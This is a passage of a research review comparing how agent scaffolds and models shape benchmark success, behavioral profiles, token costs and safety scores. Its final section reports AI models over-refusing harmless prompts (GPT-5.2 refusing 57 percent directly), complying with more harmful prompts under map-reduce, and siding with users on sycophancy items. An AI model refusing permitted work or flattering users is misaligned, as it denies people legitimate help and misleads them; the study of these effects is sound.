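In the most persuasive reversal, GLM-5.1 trails Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved scaffold and leads it by 5 in the full one, a swing of 7.5 points. With a disagreement rate of 12 percent in each scaffold, and if the two gaps are independent, the standard error of the swing would be about 4.9 points. The reversal may be real, but this experiment can't establish it. The evidence for a scaffold effect is much stronger, since all three models gained at least 8.5 points between the minimal and full versions.

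### Do model and scaffold simply add up?

If scaffolds rarely change how models rank, a tester could measure models and scaffolds separately and add the results. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) proposed this before Bulut, using the same formula without the pair effect. Individual models and scaffolds appear on several leaderboards more often than particular pairs do, so the paper could use the formula to link four coding benchmarks and predict how untested pairs would perform.

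The same increase in log-odds can add different numbers of percentage points to different models' success rates. Suppose a better scaffold adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A model that completes a task 50 percent of the time would improve to 62 percent, while one that completes it 88 percent of the time would improve to 92 percent. The gains are 12 and 4 percentage points, but there is no interaction on the log-odds scale because the scaffold adds 0.5 for both models. The formula can't represent a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another.

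Ge and colleagues found, according to Bulut, that the effects of the model and scaffold combine without interactions between particular models and scaffolds. But two of their four benchmarks used the same scaffold for every model, so those benchmarks could not reveal an interaction. They also judged predictions by how well the predictions distinguished successes from failures on individual tasks. Bulut found that most of this ability comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so a modest interaction could have little effect on the measure.

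Liu and colleagues checked whether the gap between two scaffolds depended on the model, wherever the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had results for the same two models in both scaffolds. The gap depended on the model in six of nine cases, even after they corrected for running nine tests. For example, a scaffold from the company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4.

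In two of the cases, the better scaffold depended on the model. EPAM's scaffold beat both Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to both with GPT-4o. In Bulut's figures, GPT-4o completed 26 percent of tasks in EPAM's scaffold and 38 to 39 percent in the other two. If a reversal like this is real, the scores can't be split into a fixed contribution from the model plus a fixed contribution from the scaffold, even on a different scale.

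But these reversals may partly reflect different versions of the scaffold. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 198, 277 and 314 tasks, and Liu and colleagues averaged them. Their estimate of the interaction, combined with Bulut's success rates, suggests that EPAM led Agentless by an average of no more than about 20 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If EPAM had made only the lowest-scoring submission, it would have trailed Agentless with both models. The statistical tests did not account for this variation between submissions, because they resampled tasks but treated each submission's results as fixed.

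Liu and colleagues also fitted a simple sum of model and scaffold effects to 20 average scores, and it explained 98.9 percent of the variance. This is weak evidence that the effects add, since a formula with 16 adjustable numbers would closely fit almost any 20 averages. The same study reports some of the largest scaffold differences in coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty submissions were within 8.8 percentage points of each other.

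Bulut's results fall between the two positions. On both leaderboards, the statistical model fit clearly worse without an effect for each specific pair of model and scaffold, so an agent's ability is not strictly the sum of what the model and the scaffold each contribute. But this pair effect accounts for only 4 or 5 percent of the variance where models and scaffolds cross. In 15 comparisons of two models in the same two scaffolds, the order of the two models reversed twice, both times with small gaps between them.

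Even this small share is partly an artifact of imperfect records, and a few bad files can greatly distort it. Bulut removed two submissions whose detailed results contradicted their reported scores, including one that marked every task as a failure. Keeping them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. The share may also be too low, because developers choose which pairs to submit and have little reason to publish one that works badly, so leaderboards may miss some of the largest interactions.

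### How a 3 percent share can become 80 percent

A crossed experiment on a newer benchmark gives much smaller shares for both model and scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three ready-made scaffolds, once on each of 642 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
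| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Dan and colleagues divided the variance in whether single attempts succeeded or failed by source. The task accounted for 32 percent, the model for 2.7 percent, the scaffold for 0.3 percent and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4 percent. The remaining 65 percent combines chance with effects peculiar to a task, such as a model being good at fixing one kind of bug, because it isn't possible to separate the two with only one attempt per task.

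The nine scores in the table show why the model's share is so small. If a success counts as 100 and a failure as 0, the variance of single outcomes is the success rate times the failure rate, 93.9 × 6.1, or about 570. The three models' averages differ from the grand mean by +2.3, +3.1 and −5.4 points, a variance of 14.7. That is 2.6 percent of 570, close to the published figure.

When results are averaged over the 642 tasks, the variance among the nine percentages is only 18.4. The model accounts for 14.7 of that, or 80 percent, the scaffold for 9 percent, and the interaction, with some leftover noise, for 11 percent. The figures of 2.7 and 80 percent therefore describe the same differences between models, the first for single attempts and the second for averages.

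Most of the model's share comes from Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by 0.9 points on average, and changing the scaffold changes their scores by 1.0 and 1.7 points respectively. These two meet the Binding Constraint Thesis's conditions, since they are comparable models working on long tasks, but the scaffold hardly affects their scores either. The thesis is about the size of the scaffold's effect relative to the model's, so it could still be true here, but the differences are too small to tell. Both models scored close to the maximum, and all three scaffolds were products that people already use.

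*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also tested each of two models in the same three scaffolds, using 50 terminal tasks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, accuracy again differed little among the scaffolds, but cost differed a lot.

### Outside coding

Wang and colleagues' crossed study of medical agents covers four kinds of work. The table gives percentages of the variance in average scores across five models and five scaffolds.

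| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Questions about long patient histories | 47 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| Workflows with clinical data | 36 | 10 | 14 | 40 |
| Hospital administration in a browser | 73 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 58 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

The model has the largest main effect on all four kinds of task. The scaffold matters most on long patient histories, which don't fit into a single prompt, so the agent has to find the relevant evidence in files. This roughly fits the control-theory argument, since the scaffold determines what information reaches the model. But all five models tested were open-weight models, not the closely matched frontier models that the thesis concerns.

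Much of the scaffold's effect was on whether an agent delivered an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed by as much as 54 points between scaffolds. When Wang and colleagues compared scores only on attempts where every scaffold had produced an answer, the scores differed by 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases. A scaffold can therefore lower a model's score considerably by losing an answer or running out of time, even if the answers it does deliver are just as good.

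No scaffold was best for every model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completed none of the browser tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 26 percent of them in Anthropic's Claude Code. Two other models did about equally well in both scaffolds. The best scaffold led the second best by a margin large enough to trust in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and kind of task.

Wang and colleagues also built a simple scaffold and switched off one feature at a time. Without summaries of earlier steps, the history often became too long for the prompt, and success on the browser tasks fell from 44 to 5 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 18 to 1 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Removing the planning tool reduced GPT-OSS-120B's success on those tasks to zero but left Qwen's average unchanged.

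Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a larger role for scaffolds in data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose benchmarks include web browsing and scientific work as well as coding. After accounting for differences between benchmarks and the cost of each run, they found that the scaffold explained more of the remaining variance than the model did.

This analysis controls for cost, so it answers a different question from Bulut's. Stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for cost may remove some of the difference between models. The result concerns how well an agent performs for its price, and it doesn't show that scaffolds explain more of the differences in success than models do. Most of the scaffolds in the data were also built for a single benchmark, and they were usually compared with one general-purpose scaffold.

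Their evidence on rankings is more directly relevant. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, two models kept their order only about 58 percent of the time when the scaffold changed, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings in two scaffolds were negatively correlated. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, stayed largely the same. Reversals are much more common on some benchmarks than the coding leaderboards suggest, although some are probably due to chance because there were few attempts per pair.

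### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffolds?

A capable model might need less help with planning, memory and recovering from errors. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested this idea with five models and three scaffolds, registering the predictions before collecting data. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all run by the same model. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

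Each agent had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out attempts affected by a software error in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
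| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Haiku is the weakest of the three Claude models and Opus the strongest. On the easier questions, the gap shrinks as the models get stronger, as Starace had predicted. On the harder ones it doesn't, and Opus has the largest gap in the study, answering 56 percent of Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. One plausible explanation is that a strong model has little to gain from a better scaffold on easy questions, while hard ones leave room for improvement that a weaker model can't use.

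The size of Opus's gap is uncertain. If the attempts with software errors count as failures, the gap falls from 28 to 14 points, because the errors mostly affected the two scaffolds that did better. Leaving those attempts out may exaggerate the gap, since the errors occurred when agents fetched web pages, and questions that require this may be harder. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap does not show that planning itself was responsible. Because the best score can never be lower than the worst, chance alone would produce some gap, and it may fully explain the small gaps for GPT-5.5.

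Measuring a scaffold's effect in score points can also make a strong model look less dependent on its scaffold than it is. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, Inkling scored 7.5 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, and Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points higher. But the best scaffold cut failures by a similar proportion for both models. Inkling's failure rate fell from 15.9 to 8.4 percent, a reduction of 47 percent, and Kimi K3's fell from 4.0 to 2.3 percent, a reduction of 43 percent. If each failure takes someone an hour to repair, the best scaffold saves nearly as large a share of the repair time for Kimi K3 as for Inkling.

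A model's family may predict how it responds to scaffolds better than its strength does, but not reliably. At Level 2, all three Claude models did clearly better with the planner, actor and rater than with ReAct, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference. At Level 1, though, the same three Claude models reacted quite differently to scaffolds. Opus 4.7 had a Level 2 gap of 28 points and GPT-5.5 had one of 6, although both were their companies' flagship models in the study.

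## Which working habits follow the model, and which follow the scaffold?

When two agents fix the same crashing function, one may state a plan before every command while the other runs ten without comment. Habits like these can help identify an agent. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 runs by 117 models and finds that an agent's profile of exploring, editing and checking helps predict both its model and its scaffold, even on code repositories held back from the analysis. But comparing agents that run on different models doesn't show whether a habit comes from the model or the scaffold, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) warns.

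### Measuring habits in 27,803 runs

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's influence from the scaffold's statistically. They gathered 345,667 published trajectories from 21 benchmarks, discarded unsuitable records, and kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, scaffold and kind of task. This left 27,803 trajectories to analyze, from 80 models, 50 scaffolds and 12 kinds of task.

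They described each trajectory with 318 numbers, called features. Of these, 211 come from labels that the model GPT-OSS-120B gave to the actions in every step, such as planning, reasoning, executing and evaluating. One feature is the share of labels that are "planning", and another is how often planning follows evaluating. The other 107 come from a program that sorts words into categories, and include the percentage of words such as "we" or "never".

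Zhao and colleagues then estimated the effects of task and scaffold with a mixed model, a formula that combines fixed and random factors:

feature value = baseline + task effect + scaffold effect + model effect + remainder

The formula treats tasks and scaffolds as fixed effects and models as a random effect. It includes the model effect because otherwise a scaffold that mostly runs one wordy model would seem to make models wordy. The researchers subtracted the task and scaffold effects from every run and kept the rest. For example, if a scaffold raised planning by 10 points on average, they subtracted 10 points from every run in that scaffold.

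Each feature then had to pass three tests.

| Test | Measure | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Correlation between the averages of two random halves of each model's runs on each kind of task, corrected for the smaller number of runs | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Average correlation between models' scores on different kinds of task | 0.3 | 118 |
| Discrimination | Intraclass correlation, here the share of the adjusted variance that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

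The threshold of 0.3 comes from Mischel's ceiling for consistency in people.

### Six factors

Many of the 79 features overlap, so the researchers used factor analysis to find groups of features that rise and fall together across models. The features based on actions formed two groups (the first two rows below), and those based on words formed four.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High | Low |
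|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step almost every time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models | The GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
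| Energetic | Narrates its checks with phrases such as "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models score near the average |

Some of the names are misleading. A model is called "responsible" if it writes as if it were working alongside the reader, whether or not it admits mistakes. "Talkative" describes the form of the sentences, not how many there are.

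Newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and much less "responsible" (−0.68). Planfulness is also the only factor that correlates with higher task success (0.38). This doesn't show that stating plans helps, since newer models are better for many other reasons.

The two action factors account for 78 percent of the variance in their group of features, and the four language factors account for 71 percent in theirs. These percentages describe how well the factors summarize differences among the models' averages on features that had passed the tests, and are not shares of the agents' behavior.

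### Does the profile belong to the model?

Zhao and colleagues' data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a model's profile "is a property of the model itself". Across the 79 surviving features, differences between models account for 10 to 49 percent of the adjusted variance, with an average of about 21 percent and the highest figure for the word "we". The rest lies between runs of the same model. The adjustment had already removed the average differences between tasks and scaffolds, so the model's share of the original spread would be smaller. If those differences made up half of the original spread, the model's average share would fall to about 10 percent. Most of the 318 features showed almost no difference between models.

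Even so, the average of 30 independent runs would have a reliability of 0.89 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so the profiles can show which of two models usually plans more.

Selection also partly explains why the surviving features generalize across tasks. The tests keep a feature only if the models rank in roughly the same order on it from one kind of task to another. Another 61 features were stable within a kind of task but failed this consistency test. A search for if-then signatures could start with them.

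A more serious problem is that the adjustment assumes each scaffold shifts every model by the same amount. Suppose 20 percent of model A's actions in a plain scaffold are planning, compared with 50 percent of model B's. In a second scaffold, which requires a written plan, the figure is 50 percent for both. The second scaffold raises planning by 15 points on average, so the adjustment subtracts 15 points from both models' runs in it. With equal numbers of runs in each scaffold, B's adjusted average is 15 points higher than A's. A single score per model therefore doesn't show that the models differ by 30 points in one scaffold and not at all in the other.

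Zhao and colleagues checked their factors by repeating the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared almost unchanged, while the absolutist factor changed considerably when they left out software engineering. They did not repeat the analysis with individual scaffolds left out. Two collections of runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplied 51 percent of the trajectories and covered six of the twelve kinds of task. A model may therefore look consistent across tasks partly because it ran in the same scaffold for several of them.

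The published scores allow a small test of the claim because Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with a release date in its name and once without, and the two entries are apparently the same model. On five of the factors, the entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, whereas two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average if the scores follow a bell curve. But on the absolutist factor, one entry scores +2.38 and the other −0.66. Most of the profile carried over reasonably well between sets of runs, but the absolutist score must have depended on something besides the weights, perhaps the scaffold or the settings.

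*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) also finds that models remain recognizable by their behavior in both OpenHands and OpenCode. The way models organized their steps supplied about 28 percent of the identifying evidence in each scaffold. Wording and visible explanations supplied more of the evidence in OpenCode than in OpenHands, so the best clues to a model's identity depend somewhat on the scaffold.

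The labels behind the planful and deliberate factors are also weak. When a person and GPT-OSS-120B labeled the same 56 steps, their agreement was only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random errors would mostly hide differences between models, but systematic errors could create false ones. For example, GPT-OSS-120B might label a step as planning only when the text contains an explicit plan. Some companies don't publish their models' full reasoning, which may partly explain why almost every OpenAI model scores below average on planfulness.

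### Self-descriptions and conduct

Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For people, the correlation between self-reported traits and matching behavior is about 0.30. Planfulness correlated at 0.12 with self-reported conscientiousness, and energy at 0.07 with extraversion. The "responsible" factor correlated at −0.20 with agreeableness, so models that described themselves as agreeable used, if anything, slightly fewer cooperative words.

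The matches are loose, though, since an extraverted person doesn't necessarily write "let me check" while repairing software. The reported p-values imply that the comparison included only about 65 models, so the true correlation between energy and extraversion could plausibly be from −0.18 to 0.31. That range barely includes the typical figure for people. The evidence is clearer for agreeableness, where the top of the plausible range is about 0.05.

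### How much text an agent consumes

The scaffold effects that Zhao and colleagues subtracted can matter a lot to whoever pays for an agent, because companies usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Vats and Golev measured how many tokens an agent used per solved task, counting those used in failed runs.

| Scaffold | Tokens per solved task, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax M2.5 | Tasks solved (%), Qwen / MiniMax |
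|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 28,142 | 36,950 | 48 / 38 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 841,201 | 843,286 | 50 / 46 |
| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 | 50 / 46 |

Changing the scaffold changed the cost about 40-fold and the success rate by at most 8 points. Changing the model changed the cost by a factor of at most about 1.3.

However, the figures for Goose look too low. By these figures, an average run used about 13,000 tokens over 18 to 25 turns, or roughly 500 to 750 per turn, even though scaffolds normally resend the instructions and history every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's totals from a different kind of record than the others, and they mention accounting as one possible reason for the gap. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose tokens were counted the same way, differ by factors of only 1.4 and 1.8.

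The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Vats and Golev sorted failures into categories, including running out of time, running out of turns, stopping without a solution and accepting a wrong one. Goose never accepted a wrong solution with either model, whereas OpenHands-SDK did so 6 times with Qwen and 8 times with MiniMax. That the difference appeared with both models suggests it comes from the scaffold, though two models are a small sample. OpenCode never ran out of turns, but this is less informative because it was the only scaffold without a turn limit.

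*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gave seven scaffolds the same task, making a small change to a repository and submitting it for review. It measured nearly all the runs with the same external program, which avoids most of the accounting problem. In a typical successful run, models read 14,660 tokens in the scaffold with the lowest count and 288,808 in the one with the highest. The difference is 20-fold, though the amount of text the models wrote varied only 1.7-fold. Scaffolds differ in how many tool descriptions and how much history they resend with every request. The scaffolds did not all run the same mix of models, so the 20-fold difference isn't purely a scaffold effect. But one small model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed the task with 17,416 tokens in one setup and 2.4 million in another.

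A scaffold that is expensive with one model may be cheap with another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and compared costs for the five with list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 8 percent. Mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in either of the other scaffolds, because it took 141 steps there and 104 in Claude Code.

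Liu and Han also reran many agents unchanged, as a baseline for judging how much swapping the model or scaffold matters. They scored the overlap between the files two runs edited, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Two runs of an unchanged agent scored 0.80 on average, compared with 0.79 for the same model in different scaffolds and 0.74 for different models in the same scaffold. The choice of files to edit therefore depends slightly on the model and hardly at all on the scaffold. Most of the overlap presumably comes from the task, since the bug is in the same place for every agent.

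### The same actions through different tools

A scaffold can change an agent's habits without giving it any new abilities. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested six sets of tools that allowed roughly the same actions in a code repository. Three models each attempted 65 tasks ten times with each set (11,700 runs in total). Success rates differed little between the sets.

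In the basic version, the model had only a shell. When it wrote blocks of Python code instead, it could combine several operations, which cut steps by 41.6 percent and tokens by 56.3 percent. Agents with a tool that accepted searches in ordinary language read a wider range of files, but their repairs were hardly more varied. Giving agents a scratchpad changed little, because the models mostly wrote down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

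Adding separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files lowered the cost for Qwen3Coder-30B but raised it for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3Coder-30B wrote fewer malformed commands and made fewer broken edits with the new tools. The other two models had been combining several operations in one shell command, and now took more steps.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) controlled the available actions more strictly. One of its interfaces followed the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that presents each action as a named tool with fields to fill in. In the other, the model typed text commands. Both interfaces translated the model's output into the same set of actions, which the same software carried out.

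On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B succeeded 20.1 percent of the time with MCP and 56.7 percent with text commands, and it used 54,900 more tokens per task with MCP. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with MCP on the same tasks, succeeding 67.2 percent of the time compared with 56.7 percent with text commands. In a simulated online shop, Qwen3-14B did slightly better with MCP and used 35,000 fewer tokens. No single correction for the effect of MCP could remove these differences, because the effect changes direction with the model and the task. The correction that Zhao and colleagues used may work better for the features they studied, such as word choice, but they would need to test that.

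Shi and colleagues also report that the two interfaces led to different sequences of actions or errors in 94.3 percent of 2,004 paired runs. Two runs through the same interface can also diverge, so this figure is weak evidence of the interface's effect without a baseline like the one Liu and Han used.

### Agents without a task

Scaffolds also differ in how many choices they leave to the model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) predicted agents' next actions from their earlier ones. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time for Agentless, a scaffold that follows a nearly fixed procedure, and 50 percent of the time for an open-ended agent based on Claude 3.5. A fixed procedure resembles one of Mischel's strong situations.

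Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied a situation that is probably close to the weakest possible. Six models ran three times each in the same scaffold, with a prompt that told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent could save notes for later cycles and message a human operator.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns: projects, experiments by the agent on itself, and philosophical inquiries into its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 became projects, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophical inquiries. Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each run, including one in which it experimented on its own creativity. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each divided their runs between philosophy and self-experiments.

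Three of the six models showed one pattern in all their runs. If the patterns were unrelated to the models, three or more models would do this in only about one in 80 such experiments, so the models probably do differ in this scaffold. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, however, because Szeider used settings that keep randomness low, which makes runs of the same model more alike. The agents also stopped working under the same conditions once they began asking the operator for replies. Opus sent the operator an average of 7.7 messages per run, compared with 0.7 for o3. In one Opus run, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent's final reflections turned to how limited time creates meaning.

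Szeider never changed the scaffold, so the experiment can't show whether Opus would also philosophize in a different one. Every agent's prompt included the words "You exist in cycles", which may have encouraged this.

A second part of the study did vary the model and the saved history separately. After the tenth cycle, each of the six models took over each of the 18 saved histories and rated its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Szeider published the average rating for every combination of current model and earlier model. In an analysis of variance of those 36 averages, the current model accounts for 49 percent of the variance, the model that wrote the history for 29 percent, and the interaction and noise for 22 percent. With histories from GPT-5, for example, GPT-5's average rating was 1.0 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 7.3. The ratings show that an agent's description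 of itself can depend substantially on saved text that a different model wrote, but they aren't evidence that any of the models has experiences.

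## Does the scaffold change how safe or honest a model appears?

Developers usually test a model's safety by sending it questions directly and scoring the answers, but customers may run the same model inside an agent. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras examined whether these scores still hold when the model runs in a scaffold. He registered his hypotheses before collecting data, then gave 2,617 test items to six models, all February 2026 versions.

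The items came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions about short passages. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is that it can't be determined. TruthfulQA uses multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. A third set, from XSTest and OR-Bench, has 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. In the sycophancy items, a user describes their views and asks for an opinion, and the model fails if it picks the option that matches those views.

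Each model answered the items in four ways. In direct prompting, it answered in one step. In the ReAct scaffold, it alternated between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticized the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the item into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results. After Gringras removed faulty records, 60,112 scored answers remained. The table shows the percentage of safe answers with direct prompting and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

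| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All items | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat an average change within 2 points as negligible, and both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within that range. Map-reduce produces about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 items. He built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, but the drop under map-reduce is still 5.6 points when that model is excluded.

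The multi-agent average is small partly because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA cancel out. When Gringras applied the 2-point standard to each scaffold on each benchmark, only four of the twelve combinations met it.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Suppose a multiple-choice item asks what happens to chewing gum that someone swallows, and one of the options is that it stays in the stomach for years. With direct prompting, the model sees the question and all the options together. Map-reduce handles the item in three steps:

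1. The model receives the whole item and writes sub-questions, such as "How does the body digest gum?"
2. Separate calls to the model answer the sub-questions. These calls usually contain neither the original question nor its options.
3. A final call receives those answers together with the original question and options, and the model picks an option.

Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found recognizable answer options at the first step in 75 of them. Few of the sub-question calls included the options, with 0, 3 and 5 calls doing so at the three positions. The final call again included them in 75 runs. The model therefore has to choose an option using answers to different questions.

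To find out how much this mattered, he added the answer options to every sub-question for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

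Restoring the options recovered 91 percent of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 40 percent for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The modified prompts also told the model to consider the options, so the improvement may not come from the options alone. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the original loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the task, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

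### A change in conduct or a change in measurement?

The drop affects anyone who uses map-reduce to answer such questions, but it doesn't show that the models became more biased or less honest. Gringras tested how much scores depend on question format by giving five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended version raised the average score by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57 to 42 percent in multiple-choice form but trailed it by 60 to 75 percent in open-ended form.

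Some of these gaps may come from the scoring, because another language model judged the open-ended answers while a program read the multiple-choice ones. But scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA rose when the model answered the full question without options, and fell when map-reduce removed the options from the sub-questions. Missing options alone therefore don't lower scores, and the drop more likely occurs when the model has to match its answers to the sub-questions with the options for the original question.

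Scoring errors can also look like effects of a scaffold. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras noticed a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. His scoring program had counted the pronoun "I" in "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. One framework produced long sentences and the other single letters, so the error affected them differently. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

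Other results do reflect a change in behavior. The multi-agent scaffold prompts the second copy of the model to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers. With this scaffold, the models chose "nobody can tell" more often on BBQ questions, even when the passage gave the answer. Accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on questions with the answer in the passage and rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent on those without it.

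A follow-up experiment suggests that the instructions cause this, not the extra steps. Gringras ran three versions of a scaffold that all called the model four times but differed in how strongly they instructed it to check for bias. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The most aggressive version lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. A study that compares scaffolds only by name would therefore attribute to the whole scaffold an effect that comes from one of its instructions.

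Refusal rates also changed, and lost answer options can't explain that because XSTest and OR-Bench are not multiple choice. GPT-5.2 refused 57.1 percent of the harmless prompts when asked directly and 37.1 percent in map-reduce, which is an improvement. But Llama 4 refused 94.4 percent of the harmful prompts when asked directly and 83.2 percent in map-reduce. Three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, so a scaffold that reduces all refusals can raise the safety score while the model complies with more harmful requests.

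### Half a percent of the variance

Gringras also divided the variance in whether single answers were safe.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 77.6 |

The shares add up to slightly less than 100 percent because some combinations have missing data. The benchmark's share is large mostly because the tests differ in difficulty. Models passed 91 percent of BBQ items and 34 percent of sycophancy items. The remainder includes differences between items within a benchmark, chance, and the three-way interaction, which accounts for about 0.8 percent.

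The benchmark and the remainder account for all but 5.9 percent of the variance. Of that 5.9 percent, a quarter comes from the model, about a twelfth from the scaffold and two-thirds from the three interactions. The scaffold's share is about half a percent of the total variance, and almost all of it comes from map-reduce. If the study had compared only direct prompting, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, that half percent would be about 0.01 percent, by a rough calculation from the average scores.

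The average hides large differences in the sycophancy results. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not side with the user. It omits Gemini 3 Pro because the answers recorded for it mistakenly came from a different Gemini model.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
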